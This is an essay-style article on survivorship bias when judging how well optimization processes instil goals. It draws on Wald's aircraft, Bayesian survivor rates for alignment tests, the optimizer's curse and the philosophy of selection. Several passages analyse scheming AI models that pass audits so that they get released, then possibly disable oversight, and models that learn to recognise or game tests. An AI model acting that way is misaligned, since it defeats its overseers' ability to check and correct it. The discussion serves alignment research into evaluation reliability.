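# Survivorship bias in judging how well optimization processes instill goals

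## What survivorship bias is, and what it means to instill a goal

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by the members that passed some filter. A study of century-old companies will find few ruinous decisions, because the companies that made them are gone. The same error can occur when we judge a selective process by its products. Living organisms, long-lived firms and released AI models often seem to pursue what they were selected for. But they are also the ones left after the failures dropped out, so their behaviour may be poor evidence of how often the process works.

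### Wald's aircraft

The best-known example comes from the Second World War. Around 1943 Abraham Wald, a mathematician in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, wrote eight memoranda on how to work out what brings planes down by inspecting only the ones that returned. The Center for Naval Analyses (CNA) reprinted them in 1980. By then analysts had used the method on data from the Korean and Vietnam wars.

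Wald (1980), in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, assumed that he knew how many planes had gone out, how many had returned, and how many hits each returning plane had taken, but he had no record of the hits on the lost planes. In one of his examples, which uses invented numbers, 359 of 400 planes return. Of these, 240 have no hits, 68 have one, 29 have two, 12 have three and 10 have four. If enemy fire caused every loss, 160 planes were hit and 41 of those went down.

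Suppose that a plane survives any single hit with the same probability $q$, whatever hits it has already taken. Then a fraction $q^i$ of the planes with $i$ hits will return. Dividing the number that returned with $i$ hits by $q^i$ gives the number that must have taken $i$ hits in the first place, and these numbers have to add up to 160:

$$\frac{68}{q}+\frac{29}{q^2}+\frac{12}{q^3}+\frac{10}{q^4}=160$$

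The solution is about 0.85, so a hit brings down a plane roughly 15% of the time.

Wald then estimated how often a hit to each part of the plane is fatal. In the example, the engines make up 26.9% of the plane's exposed area but have only 19.3% of the hits on returning planes. If hits fall in proportion to area, the shortfall comes from hits on planes that never came back. Scaling $q$ by the ratio of the two shares gives the probability of surviving an engine hit, $(0.193/0.269)\times 0.85 = 0.61$, so an engine hit is fatal 39% of the time. The fuselage has a larger share of the hits than of the area, and a hit there is fatal only 5% of the time.

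Wald stated that the calculation requires knowing where hits land on all planes, including those that are lost, and that this can't be learned from the returning planes alone. Suppose a plane has two areas, and every hit on the returning planes is in the first. Enemy fire might never reach the second area, or every hit there might be fatal. The returning planes would look the same in both cases. Wald proposed getting the distribution of hits from another source, either the known dispersion of the guns or a test that fires dummy bullets at a plane and records where they strike.

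In the popular version of the story, officers want to put armour where the planes have holes, and Wald tells them to put it on the parts without holes. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found very little evidence for that exchange. The best support is a later recollection by Wald's colleague W. Allen Wallis that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits. Casselman also writes that Wald offered no advice on what to do. This is nearly right, but in one sentence of the last memorandum Wald mentions that the results could guide the placing of armour. Liu, in *That Survivorship Bias Plane*, dates the most commonly posted version of the picture of a plane covered in red dots to 2021.

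### Processes, goals and filters

Wald wanted to know what a hit does to a plane. Here the question is what an optimization process does to the things it shapes. An optimization process repeatedly changes or selects things by a criterion. Examples are natural selection, market competition and the training of an AI model.

Whether such a process has instilled a goal depends on what counts as having one. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) uses a deliberately minimal definition, in which an AI has a motivation toward an outcome if something in it favours the actions that it expects to lead to that outcome. Describing an AI this way helps to predict what it will do, without assuming that it contains a distinct part that corresponds to the goal. The definition can easily be extended to animals and firms.

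Goal-fidelity is the degree to which a product pursues what the process selected for or what its designers intended. Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, an organism's success in spreading its genes through its own offspring and its effect on relatives. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* points out that ancestral selection made people care a great deal about getting enough food, yet nobody would call hunger an "aligned" motivation. A hungry person wants food, and for most of human history that desire also helped people spread their genes.

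A filter is any step that removes some candidates before anyone observes them. *When and where mortality occurs throughout the annual cycle changes with age* reports that nearly 60% of the kites in a migratory population die in their first year, mainly on the first journey south and during the long stay in Africa. Someone who watches only the breeding grounds never sees most of the birds that hatched. Markets have filters too. In *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, Nick Bostrom notes that the longest continuous records of share prices come from the American and British exchanges, and that wars, revolutions and currency collapses wiped out whole exchanges elsewhere. An investor who studies only the long records may overestimate how well shares usually do.

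The base rate is the share of all attempts, including the discarded ones, that have the intended goal. The survivor rate is the same share among only the attempts that passed the filter. For example, suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model, two of which have the intended goal, and discards seven of the other eight. The base rate is 20%, but two of the three remaining versions have the goal, so the survivor rate is about 67%.

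| | Organisms | Firms | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization process | Natural selection | Competition for customers and capital | Training, with rounds of testing and retraining |
| Goal-fidelity | How closely an animal's drives track inclusive genetic fitness | How closely a firm's decisions track profit | How closely a model pursues what its developers intended (alignment) |
| Filter | Death before breeding | Bankruptcy | An audit before release |
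| Base rate | Share of all hatchlings whose drives track fitness | Share of all firms ever founded that pursue profit | Share of all trained versions that are aligned |
| Survivor rate | The same share among breeding adults | The same share among firms still trading | The same share among released models |

An observation selection effect is a bias related to survivorship bias. It arises because some outcomes, such as a large enough catastrophe, would have left nobody to observe them. Wald's problem was different because people on the ground could count the planes that failed to return.

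### How an AI model reaches the public

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Developers first train it to predict the next fragment of text in a huge collection of writing, much of it from the internet. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a procedure scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast*, part of a scenario about future AI, describes the same loop for an imagined model and lists several goals the model could develop as a result. These include scoring highly on the metric and pursuing something that merely went along with high scores during training, such as acquiring knowledge or resources.

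Developers don't write a goal directly into a model's weights, and what earns a high score in training can differ from what they want. Mallen and Shlegeris give the example of a coding model whose score depends partly on how many automatic tests its program passes. If some of the tests contain mistakes, a model that tries only to write correct code will score lower than one that also satisfies the faulty tests, so training works against the motive the developers wanted. Goal-fidelity to the score therefore differs from goal-fidelity to the developers' intention, and for AI models alignment means fidelity to the intention.

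Before releasing a model, developers run it through evaluations, look for signs of its reasoning, set traps in which it could misbehave, and talk to it. If they dislike what they find, they change the training and try again. By the time the public uses a model, selection has therefore happened at two levels. Training strengthened some behaviours within each version, and the developers chose among versions.

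### Three ways that survivors can come to look faithful

Suppose that every released model behaves well. An outside observer may not be able to tell which of three histories led to this result. Training may have given most versions the intended goal, leaving few for testing to remove. Training may have given only a few versions the goal, and testing removed the rest. Or versions without the goal may have passed the tests, by luck or because they had learned what the tests reward.

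Field biologists face a version of this problem and can address part of it by tracking the same animals at several ages. Older migratory birds often navigate better than younger ones, which could be because birds learn or because bad navigators die young. Wynn, Kürten and colleagues (2025), in *Selective disappearance based on navigational efficiency in a long‐lived seabird*, collected 228 migration tracks from 102 common terns aged 3 to 22. Twice a day along each track, they measured the angle between the bird's heading and the direct line to its destination. Birds that were older on average strayed less, by about 1 degree per year of age. But individuals tracked at several ages did not improve, and got slightly worse by an amount within the noise.

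Older terns therefore probably seem more skilled because less skilled birds have died. Emigration could produce the same pattern, but no bird that had bred in this colony has ever been found breeding elsewhere. The evidence is still correlational, and disease might make a bird both stray and die. Terns may also learn before they first breed, when they are harder to track. Other species do seem to learn as they age. *Learning shapes the development of migratory behavior* reports that crosswinds disturbed the routes of white storks less as the birds gained experience. Navigation is a skill, not a goal, but the same method applies to goals, because only repeated measurements of the same individuals can distinguish a process that improves its products from one that discards the bad ones.

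Repeated measurement helps less with candidates that pass without having the goal, some of which are just lucky. Bostrom quotes a story from Francis Bacon about a man in a temple, looking at a picture of people who had made vows to the gods and escaped shipwreck. The man asked where the pictures were of those who had drowned after making their vows. Every survivor pictured would have made a vow even if the vows did nothing.

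An AI model can also pass because passing serves some other aim. Mallen and Shlegeris describe several motives that would all earn top scores in a simplified picture of training. A model might want the score itself. It might be what they call a schemer, a model that has a long-term goal and behaves well so that developers will release it and give it influence. Or it might have a set of narrower habits that happen to fit the training tasks. Testing should catch many models that want only the score, since developers can offer a high score for doing something harmful and see which models accept. A competent schemer would refuse. So testing may favour models with the intended motive, but it will also favour competent schemers where it cannot tell them apart from those models.

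Retraining adds to the difficulty, because developers who keep finding bad behaviour may end up training on something very close to their own tests. This can produce a model with a drive to behave well in tests, or one that is better at noticing them. Mallen and Shlegeris think this happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the AI company Anthropic released in 2025. They argue that good scores alone cannot show whether today's models are mostly schemers, but they do not claim that they are.

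### Three questions about a process and its survivors

A person might use a group of well-behaved survivors to judge how often the process succeeds, how good those survivors are, or how the next product will turn out under new conditions. Survivorship bias causes errors about the success rate and the next product, but not necessarily about the survivors themselves.

Bostrom's simplest example, which he takes from the astronomer Arthur Eddington, illustrates the difference. A net brings up a hundred fish, all longer than six inches, but the mesh lets smaller fish escape. The catch is no evidence that the pond lacks small fish, but anyone who only wants to cook the catch can ignore the fish that escaped. Similarly, someone who uses a released AI model can reasonably care about the survivor rate and ignore the versions that the developer discarded. But just as the net guarantees only the length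 of the fish, an audit of behaviour guarantees, at best, only the behaviour that it examined.

Forecasting is harder because conditions can change. The survivor rate is a fair guide to the next product if that product comes out of the same process, passes the same filter and meets the same conditions. Wald wrote that predicting losses in future combats requires studying the factors that vary from one combat to the next, such as the angle of attack and the enemy's guns. In his last invented example, a flak hit on an engine is fatal about 12% of the time and a hit from a 20-millimetre cannon about 53%. An average taken from missions that met mostly flak would greatly understate the danger of an engine hit for a crew about to meet cannon.

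For an AI model, the new conditions often come with release, when it has more freedom and the stakes are higher than in training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a 2026 follow-up by Mallen, emphasizes that models that behave almost identically in training can behave radically differently afterwards, depending on their motives. A model that seeks long-term power has reason to behave well until release and then, perhaps, to disable the systems that oversee it. A model with only a patchwork of habits tuned to its training tasks is much less likely to pursue such an unfamiliar plan competently. Mallen adds that selection may not even be the main influence on what advanced models come to want, because they may revise their aims through reflection or through something like culture, as they share information with one another. A model's motives could therefore change after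 its developer's last test.

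## How filtering changes the success rate among survivors

In the earlier example of ten model versions, discarding seven bad ones raised the share with the intended goal from 20% to 67%. How much the share rises depends on the base rate, on how often the filter passes candidates that have the goal, and on how often it passes those that lack it.

### Computing the survivor rate

Let $q$ now stand for the base rate, $a$ for the probability that an aligned candidate passes a test, and $b$ for the probability that a misaligned one passes. A good test has a high $a$, which means a low false-alarm rate (it rarely flags aligned candidates), and a low $b$, which means high sensitivity (it usually flags misaligned ones). Of all attempts, a fraction $qa$ are aligned and pass, and a fraction $(1-q)b$ are misaligned and pass. Dividing the first fraction by the sum of the two gives the survivor rate:

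$$s=\frac{qa}{qa+(1-q)b}$$

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence.

Alignment researchers have argued over a simple case. A developer has a long list of ideas for training an aligned model, but 90% of them produce a misaligned one. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The developer picks an idea at random, trains a model, runs the test only after training ends, discards the model if it fails, and repeats until one passes.

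Of every 100 models trained this way, 10 are aligned, and 9 of those pass. The other 90 are misaligned, and 9 of those pass too, so half of the survivors are aligned. Since 18 models in 100 pass, the developer needs $1/0.18$, or about 5.6, attempts on average to get one that passes. The filter has raised the success rate from 10% to 50%. This is a large gain, but the result is still far below the 90% someone might expect from a test that is right 90% of the time.

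Writing the formula in odds shows what the test contributes:

$$\frac{s}{1-s}=\frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{a}{b}$$

The test multiplies the odds of alignment by $a/b$, here by 9. If only 1% of attempts are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, the odds go from 1:99 to 2:99, and about 2% of survivors are aligned. Adding more tests helps if their mistakes are independent, because the ratios then multiply. Two independent 90% tests would bring the first developer's survivor rate to 90%, but the developer would need about 11 attempts per survivor instead of 5.6. With the weak test and the 1% base rate, it would take seven independent tests to get past 50%. Independence is hard to achieve, though, since a model that behaves well because it has recognized one test may well recognize the next.

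### Why good behaviour among survivors may reveal nothing about the base rate

Suppose an outsider repeats the developer's test on a released model, and the test always gives the same result for the same model. The table shows what happens at four base rates, using the 90% test in each case.

| Base rate | Average attempts until a pass | Survivor rate | Survivors that pass the same test again |
|---|---|---|---|
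| 1% | 9.3 | 8% | 100% |
| 10% | 5.6 | 50% | 100% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 90% | 100% |
| 80% | 1.4 | 97% | 100% |

The last column is the same for every base rate. An observation is evidence about the base rate only if some base rates make it more likely than others do, and here every base rate makes it certain. The check should therefore not change the outsider's opinion of the training process. Examining a thousand survivors instead of one doesn't help, since all thousand had to pass the filter to survive.

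The problem matters because the third column does change. Survivors can have the same spotless record whether 97% or 8% of them are aligned.

A survivor's good behaviour is evidence only where nobody selected for that behaviour, so an outsider learns by checking for things the filter missed. If a second test were as accurate as the developer's but made its mistakes independently, about 88% of survivors would pass it at a base rate of 80%, but only half would pass at a base rate of 10%.

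### What the number of attempts adds

The second column of the table also changes, and an outsider could use it if the developer disclosed how many models it had thrown away. Suppose 80% of attempts produce an aligned model in an "easy" world and 10% do in a "hard" one. Under the same test, a single attempt passes with probability $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=0.74$ in the easy world and 0.18 in the hard one.

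A developer that keeps trying will eventually get a pass in either world, so knowing that the model passed doesn't help us tell which world we are in unless we also know on which attempt it passed.

| First pass comes on attempt | Probability in the easy world | Probability in the hard world | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 18% | Easy, by 4 to 1 |
| 2 | 19% | 15% | Easy, by 1.3 to 1 |
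| 3 | 5% | 12% | Hard, by 2.4 to 1 |
| 6 | 0.09% | 6.7% | Hard, by 76 to 1 |

Each failure multiplies the odds of the hard world by $0.82/0.26$, or about 3.2, so a few failures can outweigh strong prior optimism. The final model may look the same in all four rows.

The number of attempts also changes how far to trust the model that passed. For someone who starts out thinking the two worlds are equally likely, the chance that the model is aligned is 88% if the first attempt passes. If the first pass comes on the sixth attempt, the chance is 51%, because the person is now almost sure they are in the hard world, where half of the survivors are misaligned. If the developer would have continued until something passed and has not disclosed the number of attempts, the chance is 74%.

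### Rejecting on a test and training against it

So far the developer has only discarded models that fail the test and made new ones. The developer could instead train against the test, using a training objective that penalizes failure, so that training adjusts the model until it passes.

The two policies can have very different results. Rejecting a model has no effect on the next one, so if 10% of misaligned models would have passed before the developer started using the test, 10% still will. Training against the test, however, changes the models. Suppose the test is easy to get around, so that a small change to the weights of any misaligned model that fails would give a misaligned model that passes. Training pushes the weights toward removing the penalty, and this small change may be the nearest one that does so. In the extreme, every misaligned model ends up passing, as does every aligned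 one. Then $a$ and $b$ both equal 1, and the formula gives the base rate, so the developer's first model passes but has only a 10% chance of being aligned.

For example, suppose Alice and Bob each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French, and both test for this by asking for a translation of one sentence. Alice stops strangers in the street and asks them to translate it on the spot. The first to succeed will very probably speak French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, then waits round the corner. Whoever walks past first can get the translation from a chatbot and collect the money, so the winner is no more likely to speak French than any other passer-by.

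Alice's test works because the people she meets had no chance to adapt to it. Given the assumptions, the result for rejection follows from the formula, but the result for training is only a prediction about what the training algorithm will find. Training might instead turn some misaligned models into aligned ones.

### Where the simple case breaks down

The calculation for rejection treats each attempt as independent, with a 10% chance of success. Critics of the argument object that real attempts are much less independent. The ideas on a developer's list come from people who read the same research and train similar networks on similar text. Perhaps most of the ideas work because alignment is easy, or hardly any do because it is hard.

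Correlation of this kind can undo the benefit of retrying. In the most extreme version, there is a 10% chance that every idea on the list works and a 90% chance that none does. The average success rate is still 10%, and a pass on the first attempt still means a 50% chance of alignment. But a developer that retries until something passes will get a pass whether or not any of the ideas work, so a pass after an unknown number of attempts leaves the chance at 10%, which is as bad as training against the test. If the developer reports the number of attempts, the chance of alignment is 10% when the first pass comes on the second attempt and about 1% when it comes on the third. Rejection improves the odds only where some of the ideas work and others don't. Defenders of rejection accept this, but reply that some ideas will probably fail even if alignment is fairly easy.

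Developers also learn from failure, choosing next ideas that seem more likely to pass. This could raise the base rate, if they learn which ideas produce aligned models, but it could also raise the pass rate of misaligned models, if they learn which ideas suit the test. A developer can't distinguish these effects from the overall pass rate alone. Suppose that the share of models that pass climbs from 18% to 50% over a year. If the base rate has risen to 50% and the test is as accurate as before, 90% of survivors are now aligned. If the base rate is still 10% and misaligned models have become better at passing, only 18% of survivors are aligned.

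Machine learning offers some reassurance here. Developers routinely compare versions of a model on a validation set, which is a set of examples kept out of training, and use the results to decide what to try next. They can overfit to this set by choosing versions that suit those particular examples, but in practice this is a much smaller problem than overfitting to the training data. This is less reassuring for alignment than for tasks like image recognition, because a model may behave differently when someone is checking its alignment.

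Another objection is that there is no untouched starting point to protect. Ordinary training objectives already reward things that correlate with alignment, such as answers that human judges approve of, and the training text may include descriptions of the tests a developer plans to use. A reply to the original argument develops this point with the odds formula. The odds among survivors are the base odds times the ratio $a/b$, and training on a test can change both factors. Suppose it makes the test worthless, so that $a/b$ falls from 9 to 1, but raises the base rate from 10% to 60%. The survivor rate is then 60%, compared with 50% under rejection, and the developer needs one attempt instead of 5.6. With these numbers, training on the test gives a higher survivor rate than rejection whenever it raises the base rate above 50%.

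The reply suggests this could happen because a model early in training may be too weak to fake a test. Pressure to pass would then push it toward the intended goal, and goals acquired early may persist as it grows more capable. But training on a badly chosen test can do harm. A test that rewards a model for admitting to few mistakes is harder for an honest model with some faults than for a liar. Suppose 10% of models are aligned, and half of those pass such a test while 90% of the misaligned ones do. Then only about 6% of the models that pass are aligned, and the developer would do better to ignore the test.

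The reply shows that rejecting models isn't always the better way to produce an aligned one, but training on a test still usually makes it less informative as a measurement. The values of $a$ and $b$ measured on models that hadn't been trained on the test no longer apply, so anyone who wants to know the survivor rate has to measure them again or use another test. One compromise is to train on some tests and reserve others for the final check, which works to the extent that the reserved tests fail in different cases from the ones used in training.

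### The optimizer's curse

Real audits often give a score instead of a pass or fail, and a developer with several candidates will be inclined to release the highest-scoring one. That score will usually be too high, even if nobody trained on the test and every individual score is fair.

James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Their simplest example, reproduced in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), has three options with the same true value. An analyst makes an unbiased estimate of each, with independent random errors, and picks the option with the highest estimate. On average, that estimate exceeds the true value by 0.85 standard deviations of the error. The excess rises to 1.03 standard deviations with four options and 1.54 with ten.

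Suppose auditors test ten versions of a model, each of which would behave well in 70% of all the situations they could set up. They try each version in 100 situations, chosen separately for each. A version's score then varies by about 4.6 points through luck, so the best of the ten will score about 77% on average. The developer releases that version and reports that it behaves well 77% of the time, but for users it behaves well only 70% of the time.

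The proof compares the chosen option with the one that is truly best. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high, because otherwise the analyst would have chosen differently, and its true value is no higher. Its estimate minus its true value must therefore be at least as large as the same difference for the best option, which averages zero.

Choosing the highest score is still reasonable. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, emphasizes that the decision may be perfectly good and that the error lies in taking the winning estimate at face value. The error also shrinks when the options really differ, since the best one then tends to score highest, but it shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. In their example, the three true values lie one standard deviation apart, and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. The original paper put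 the average excess at 0.22. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) traced that figure to a simulation mistake and replaced it with 0.54. Errors that all the options share reduce the excess, because a mistake that lifts every estimate equally gives none of them an advantage. Auditing all ten versions in the same 100 situations would therefore help somewhat.

A pass mark has a similar effect. Marks (2013), in *The Satisficer's Curse*, describes how people systematically overvalue uncertain options that they accept because the estimated value exceeds a threshold. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give an example of how large this effect can be. Suppose that a change makes an AI system 5 points worse, that the measurement has a standard error of 5 points, and that the developer keeps any change that seems to help. The developer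 would keep such a change 16% of the time, and in those cases it would appear to improve the system by 2.6 points on average.

Hu and Tang also measured the effect in practice. They had small language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, keeping a rewrite if it scored better than the current version on a fixed set of test items. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites were real improvements, depending on the task and model. Hu and Tang then scored the surviving instructions on 600 items that had played no part in the selection. The loop's final score was 13 to 20 points too high when it reused the same 16 items to choose rewrites, and 1 to 5 points too high when it reused 256.

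Larger tests reduce the problem on public leaderboards too, but they don't remove it. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks on which 173 models had scores. They repeatedly drew smaller samples of the tasks, ranked the models on each, and measured how far the winner's score in the sample exceeded its score on the full set. After scaling the result to the full 500 tasks, they estimated that the leading score of 79.2% was about 0.9 points too high. The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated excess ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

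Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior judgement of how good such options usually are, which pulls extreme scores back toward the average. Ben-Haim asks where these prior probabilities would come from. The question is hard to answer for alignment, because the prior is a judgement about the base rate, which nobody outside the developer can see.

The other remedy is to measure the winner again on fresh items. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and the final instructions on 64 unused items removed the average error in the reported gain, although any single estimate could still be off by about 6 points. Fresh items correct for luck, but not for a test that measures the wrong thing. They also won't expose a schemer that behaved well on the original items, because it will behave well on the new ones too.

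### A simulation of repeated alignment tests

Luck and a flawed test can also combine over many rounds, as developers build new models from the ones that scored well. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) modelled this using ideas from evolutionary theory. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", Eicher's term for any information that influences what a model does. A belief has a true value, which is how much good or harm it does in the world, and an alignment signal, which is how much it adds to the model's test score. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it does harm but raises the score.

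In the basic version, the simulation draws both numbers at random with a chosen correlation $\rho$ between them. The share of beliefs that are deceptive at the start is then

$$\frac14-\frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}$$

which is 25% when the test is unrelated to true value, about 10% at a correlation of 0.8, and zero when the test is perfect. The simulation then scores every model on the test and fills the next generation with copies, taking more copies from models with higher scores. Eicher ran each setting 50 times.

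Better tests led to better models. As the correlation rose from 0 to 1, the average true value rose from about zero to 0.40, and the final share of deceptive beliefs fell from 35% to zero. Even at 0.8, which would be excellent for a real test, different deceptive beliefs took over the population in different runs. With a useless test, selection left matters worse than at the start, because it favoured beliefs that raised the score, half of which were harmful.

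The average final test score, however, stayed between 0.39 and 0.43 across the whole range of correlations. Someone who saw only the last generation's scores could not have told whether the test that shaped the population was perfect or worthless. The simulation thus reproduces the flat last column of the first table, but with no pass mark and with many rounds of selection instead of one.

Eicher then drew the beliefs from three clusters, one benign, one neutral and one deceptive. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the beliefs, the final share of deceptive beliefs was about 32%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the final share includes every harmful belief that raises the score, and the neutral cluster, which is centred close to zero on both measures, contains some of those from the start.

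Random changes between generations gave selection more variation to act on. Under strong selection, they raised the final test score from 0.70 to 0.96, but the average true value stayed slightly below zero. Of the remedies Eicher tried, revising the test to target common deceptive beliefs lowered true value when used alone. Improving the correlation over time cut the share of deceptive beliefs by about 4 percentage points. Combining both remedies with random changes cut that share by about 9 points and raised true value without lowering test scores. Eicher did not test the remedies in pairs, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

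The simulation contains no real AI models. Its beliefs act independently, a single kind of evaluator judges them all, and no model detects that it is being tested. Eicher acknowledges that the starting distributions may not resemble real ones. Most of the results depend on the correlation between test score and true value. Eicher set this correlation by hand, and its size in the audits that AI developers actually run is unknown.

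## Whether selection gives individuals their goals or only sorts them

The calculations so far have treated the filter as separate from the process that makes the candidates. A biologist might object that the two aren't separate in evolution. Animals feel hunger because ancestors that didn't seek food died without offspring. If removing failures is how living things came to have goals, correcting for the removal would leave out the process we want to judge.

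The objection depends on whether selection gives individuals their traits or only determines which individuals are around to have them. Philosophers of biology have argued about this since the 1980s. Their examples are mostly thumbs, necks and colours, but an animal's drives are traits too.

### Sober's classroom

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober imagined a classroom that admits only children who can read at third-grade level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room reads at that level, but not why Sam, one of the children, does. Sam could read that well before he was admitted, and he would read just as well if the school had admitted everyone. To explain his reading, we would have to look at how he learned.

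Sober argued that natural selection is similar. It can explain how common a trait is in a population, but to explain why one organism has the trait, we need to know what it inherited and how it developed. Philosophers call this the Negative View and its denial the Positive View.

Helgeson (2015), in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate over Selection*, gives a precise statement of Sober's view. Selection may explain why an organism with some adaptation is here rather than a different organism without it, but it can't explain why that same organism has the adaptation rather than lacking it. For example, on this view selection may explain why the giraffes alive today are long-necked animals rather than other, shorter-necked ones, but not why a particular giraffe has a long neck rather than a short one.

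Sober supported this with a small family tree. Organism 3 has trait G and leaves two offspring, organisms 4 and 5, which inherit G. Organism 2 has the alternative trait B and leaves none. Selection for G explains this difference in offspring. If selection had favoured B instead, organism 3 might have failed to reproduce, and organism 4 would never have existed. Organism 3 might also have reproduced anyway, and organism 4 would still have inherited G. Organism 4 would not have had B in either case.

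Birch (2012), in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, defends the Positive View but rejects one argument for it. The argument is that selection for a trait helped an animal's ancestors to reproduce, so it helps explain why the animal exists, and therefore why it has the trait. By the same reasoning, if our ancestors had benefited from having an appendix, that would help explain why we have opposable thumbs.

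### Neander's reply

Karen Neander answered Sober in 1988 and again in 1995. She argued that he had considered only a single round of selection and had treated selection as a sieve that creates nothing. In cumulative selection, each round starts from the survivors of the last one, so selection affects which variants can arise next.

The biologist Hugo de Vries used the word "sieve" in 1906, long before this debate, to argue that selection acts only after a mutation has produced something to select. In his textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, Peter Godfrey-Smith accepts that every variant has to arise before selection can favour it, but explains why selection still helps to produce new traits.

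Suppose a useful trait needs two genetic changes, and mutation produces each independently in one newborn out of 10,000. The population has 10,000 newborns per generation. If animals with only the first change leave no offspring, both changes have to appear in the same newborn. This happens once in 100 million births, or once in 10,000 generations on average. Over 1,000 generations, the chance that the trait appears even once is about 10%.

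If the first change is useful by itself and spreads to the whole population within 200 generations, newborns after that need only the second change, so the trait appears about once per generation. It is practically certain to appear in the remaining 800 generations. The mutation rate is the same, but the combination arises 10,000 times as often because the first change has spread.

Killing the animals that lacked the first change would not have had this effect. Suppose a cull left a single animal with the first change, and it and each of its descendants had one offspring. Every animal would then have the first change, but the second would still take 10,000 generations on average, because only one animal is born per generation. The wait shortens only if the survivors multiply. Godfrey-Smith therefore thinks the sieve is a poor metaphor for selection, which amplifies some variants as well as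 removing others.

Selection must also be repeated to affect what arises later. The ancient philosophers Empedocles and Lucretius imagined that, early in history, nature produced all kinds of creatures and the monsters died off. In their account this happened only once, so the deaths had no effect on what nature produced next. The trait must also take several steps to evolve. If one mutation could produce it in any animal, spreading a precursor would not make it more likely to arise.

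### Which individual, and compared with what

Neander's argument shows that selection helps to create kinds of trait, but Sober's claim was about individuals, as Denis Walsh pointed out in 1998. According to Cheng's *Organismic Traits and the Explanatory Scope of Natural Selection* (2025), Walsh found two meanings in the statement that selection explains why an organism in some population has a trait. It could mean that selection explains why the population contains any organism with the trait, or that selection explains why a particular organism has it. Walsh accepted the first claim but denied the second, however many rounds of selection there had been. In 2020 Sober confirmed that the Negative View isn't about whether selection is creative.

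Sober's family tree also assumes that organism 4 could not have had a different parent. If it could have, then under selection for B it might have been born to organism 2 and inherited B. Pust (2001), in *Natural Selection Explanation and Origin Essentialism*, identified the unstated premise as origin essentialism, the doctrine that an organism could not have come from parents other than its actual ones. Mohan Matthen had independently noticed the same premise and objected that population genetics does not support it. But Pust acknowledges that rejecting the premise would not by itself prove the Positive View. Its defenders would need another rule for deciding which organism, in an imagined history, counts as organism 4.

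Helgeson argues that nobody has supplied a satisfactory rule for deciding which organism in an altered evolutionary history, if any, is the same individual as a real one. We don't need such a rule in everyday cases, because a runner who says "if I had trained harder, I might have finished" is talking about a person who existed before the training began. In evolution, the imagined change happens generations before the organism is born, so the organism shares no earlier life with anything in the altered history. To show the danger of matching individuals without a rule, Helgeson describes a man who says he reached work at 9:00 rather than 9:30 because he woke up this morning. Asked what would have happened if he had died in the night, the man produces imaginary security footage of his colleague Charlotte arriving at 9:30 and says that it shows him.

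Birch grants the Negative View's assumption about identity but disputes its test for explanation. On this test, selection for G helps explain why an organism has G rather than B only if selection for B would have given that organism B. Birch gives the example of a traveller stuck in London because there are leaves on the line and the train drivers in Paris are on strike. Neither clearing the leaves nor ending the strike would on its own have got the traveller to Paris. The test therefore implies that neither obstacle helps explain why the traveller is still in London, although both obviously do.

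Birch's biological example is a dark moth with dark parents, living where pale moths always die before they can breed. If the parents had carried the gene for pale colouring, they would have died young and the moth would not exist, so it would not have been pale. The test therefore implies that the parents' genes don't help explain the moth's colour, which is absurd. Birch prefers the philosopher Michael Strevens's method of imagining the most plausible history in which the organism has the other trait, and then listing what had to change. If we ask why a bat has fur rather than feathers, the list will probably include different selection pressures, because the intermediate forms would have died out under the actual ones.

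Witteveen (2019), in *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation*, replies that anyone who asks why the moth is dark rather than pale has already assumed that the moth exists, so we should compare only histories in which it does. In those histories, the parents' genes still determine the moth's colour, but selection makes no difference to it, because selection can affect only whether the moth exists. Witteveen raises the same objection to Birch's use of Strevens's method.

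This answers the moth example well, but only because of what the question takes for granted, and many defenders of the Positive View seem to be asking a different question. For instance, Nanay's *Can Cumulative Selection Explain Adaptation?* (2005) argued that when resources are limited, an animal's mother may have survived only because competitors without her trait died. Their deaths then help to explain why the animal has the trait. Helgeson's *What selection can and cannot explain* (2013) replied that this doesn't answer Sober, who never denied that selection affects which animals exist. Helgeson's later paper suggests that some defenders of the Positive View want to know why O has the adaptation, without any "rather than". If so, both sides may be right. Cheng reaches much the same conclusion and considers both questions legitimate.

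Cheng nevertheless argues that the Negative View is false as a universal claim. Suppose an animal picks up the more common of two competing strains of microbe after birth, and each strain gives it a different trait. If selection had favoured the rare strain and wiped out the common one, the same animal would have picked up the rare strain and acquired the other trait. Some defenders of the Negative View restrict it to genes to avoid such cases, but bacteria can pick up genes from other living bacteria, so selection in one species can affect which genes an existing member of another species has.

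These disputes about identity matter less for survivorship bias, because a base rate covers all attempts, whichever organisms or models they are. It matters more whether removing failures changes the next batch of candidates, and Neander's argument shows that it can.

### Separating sorting from change

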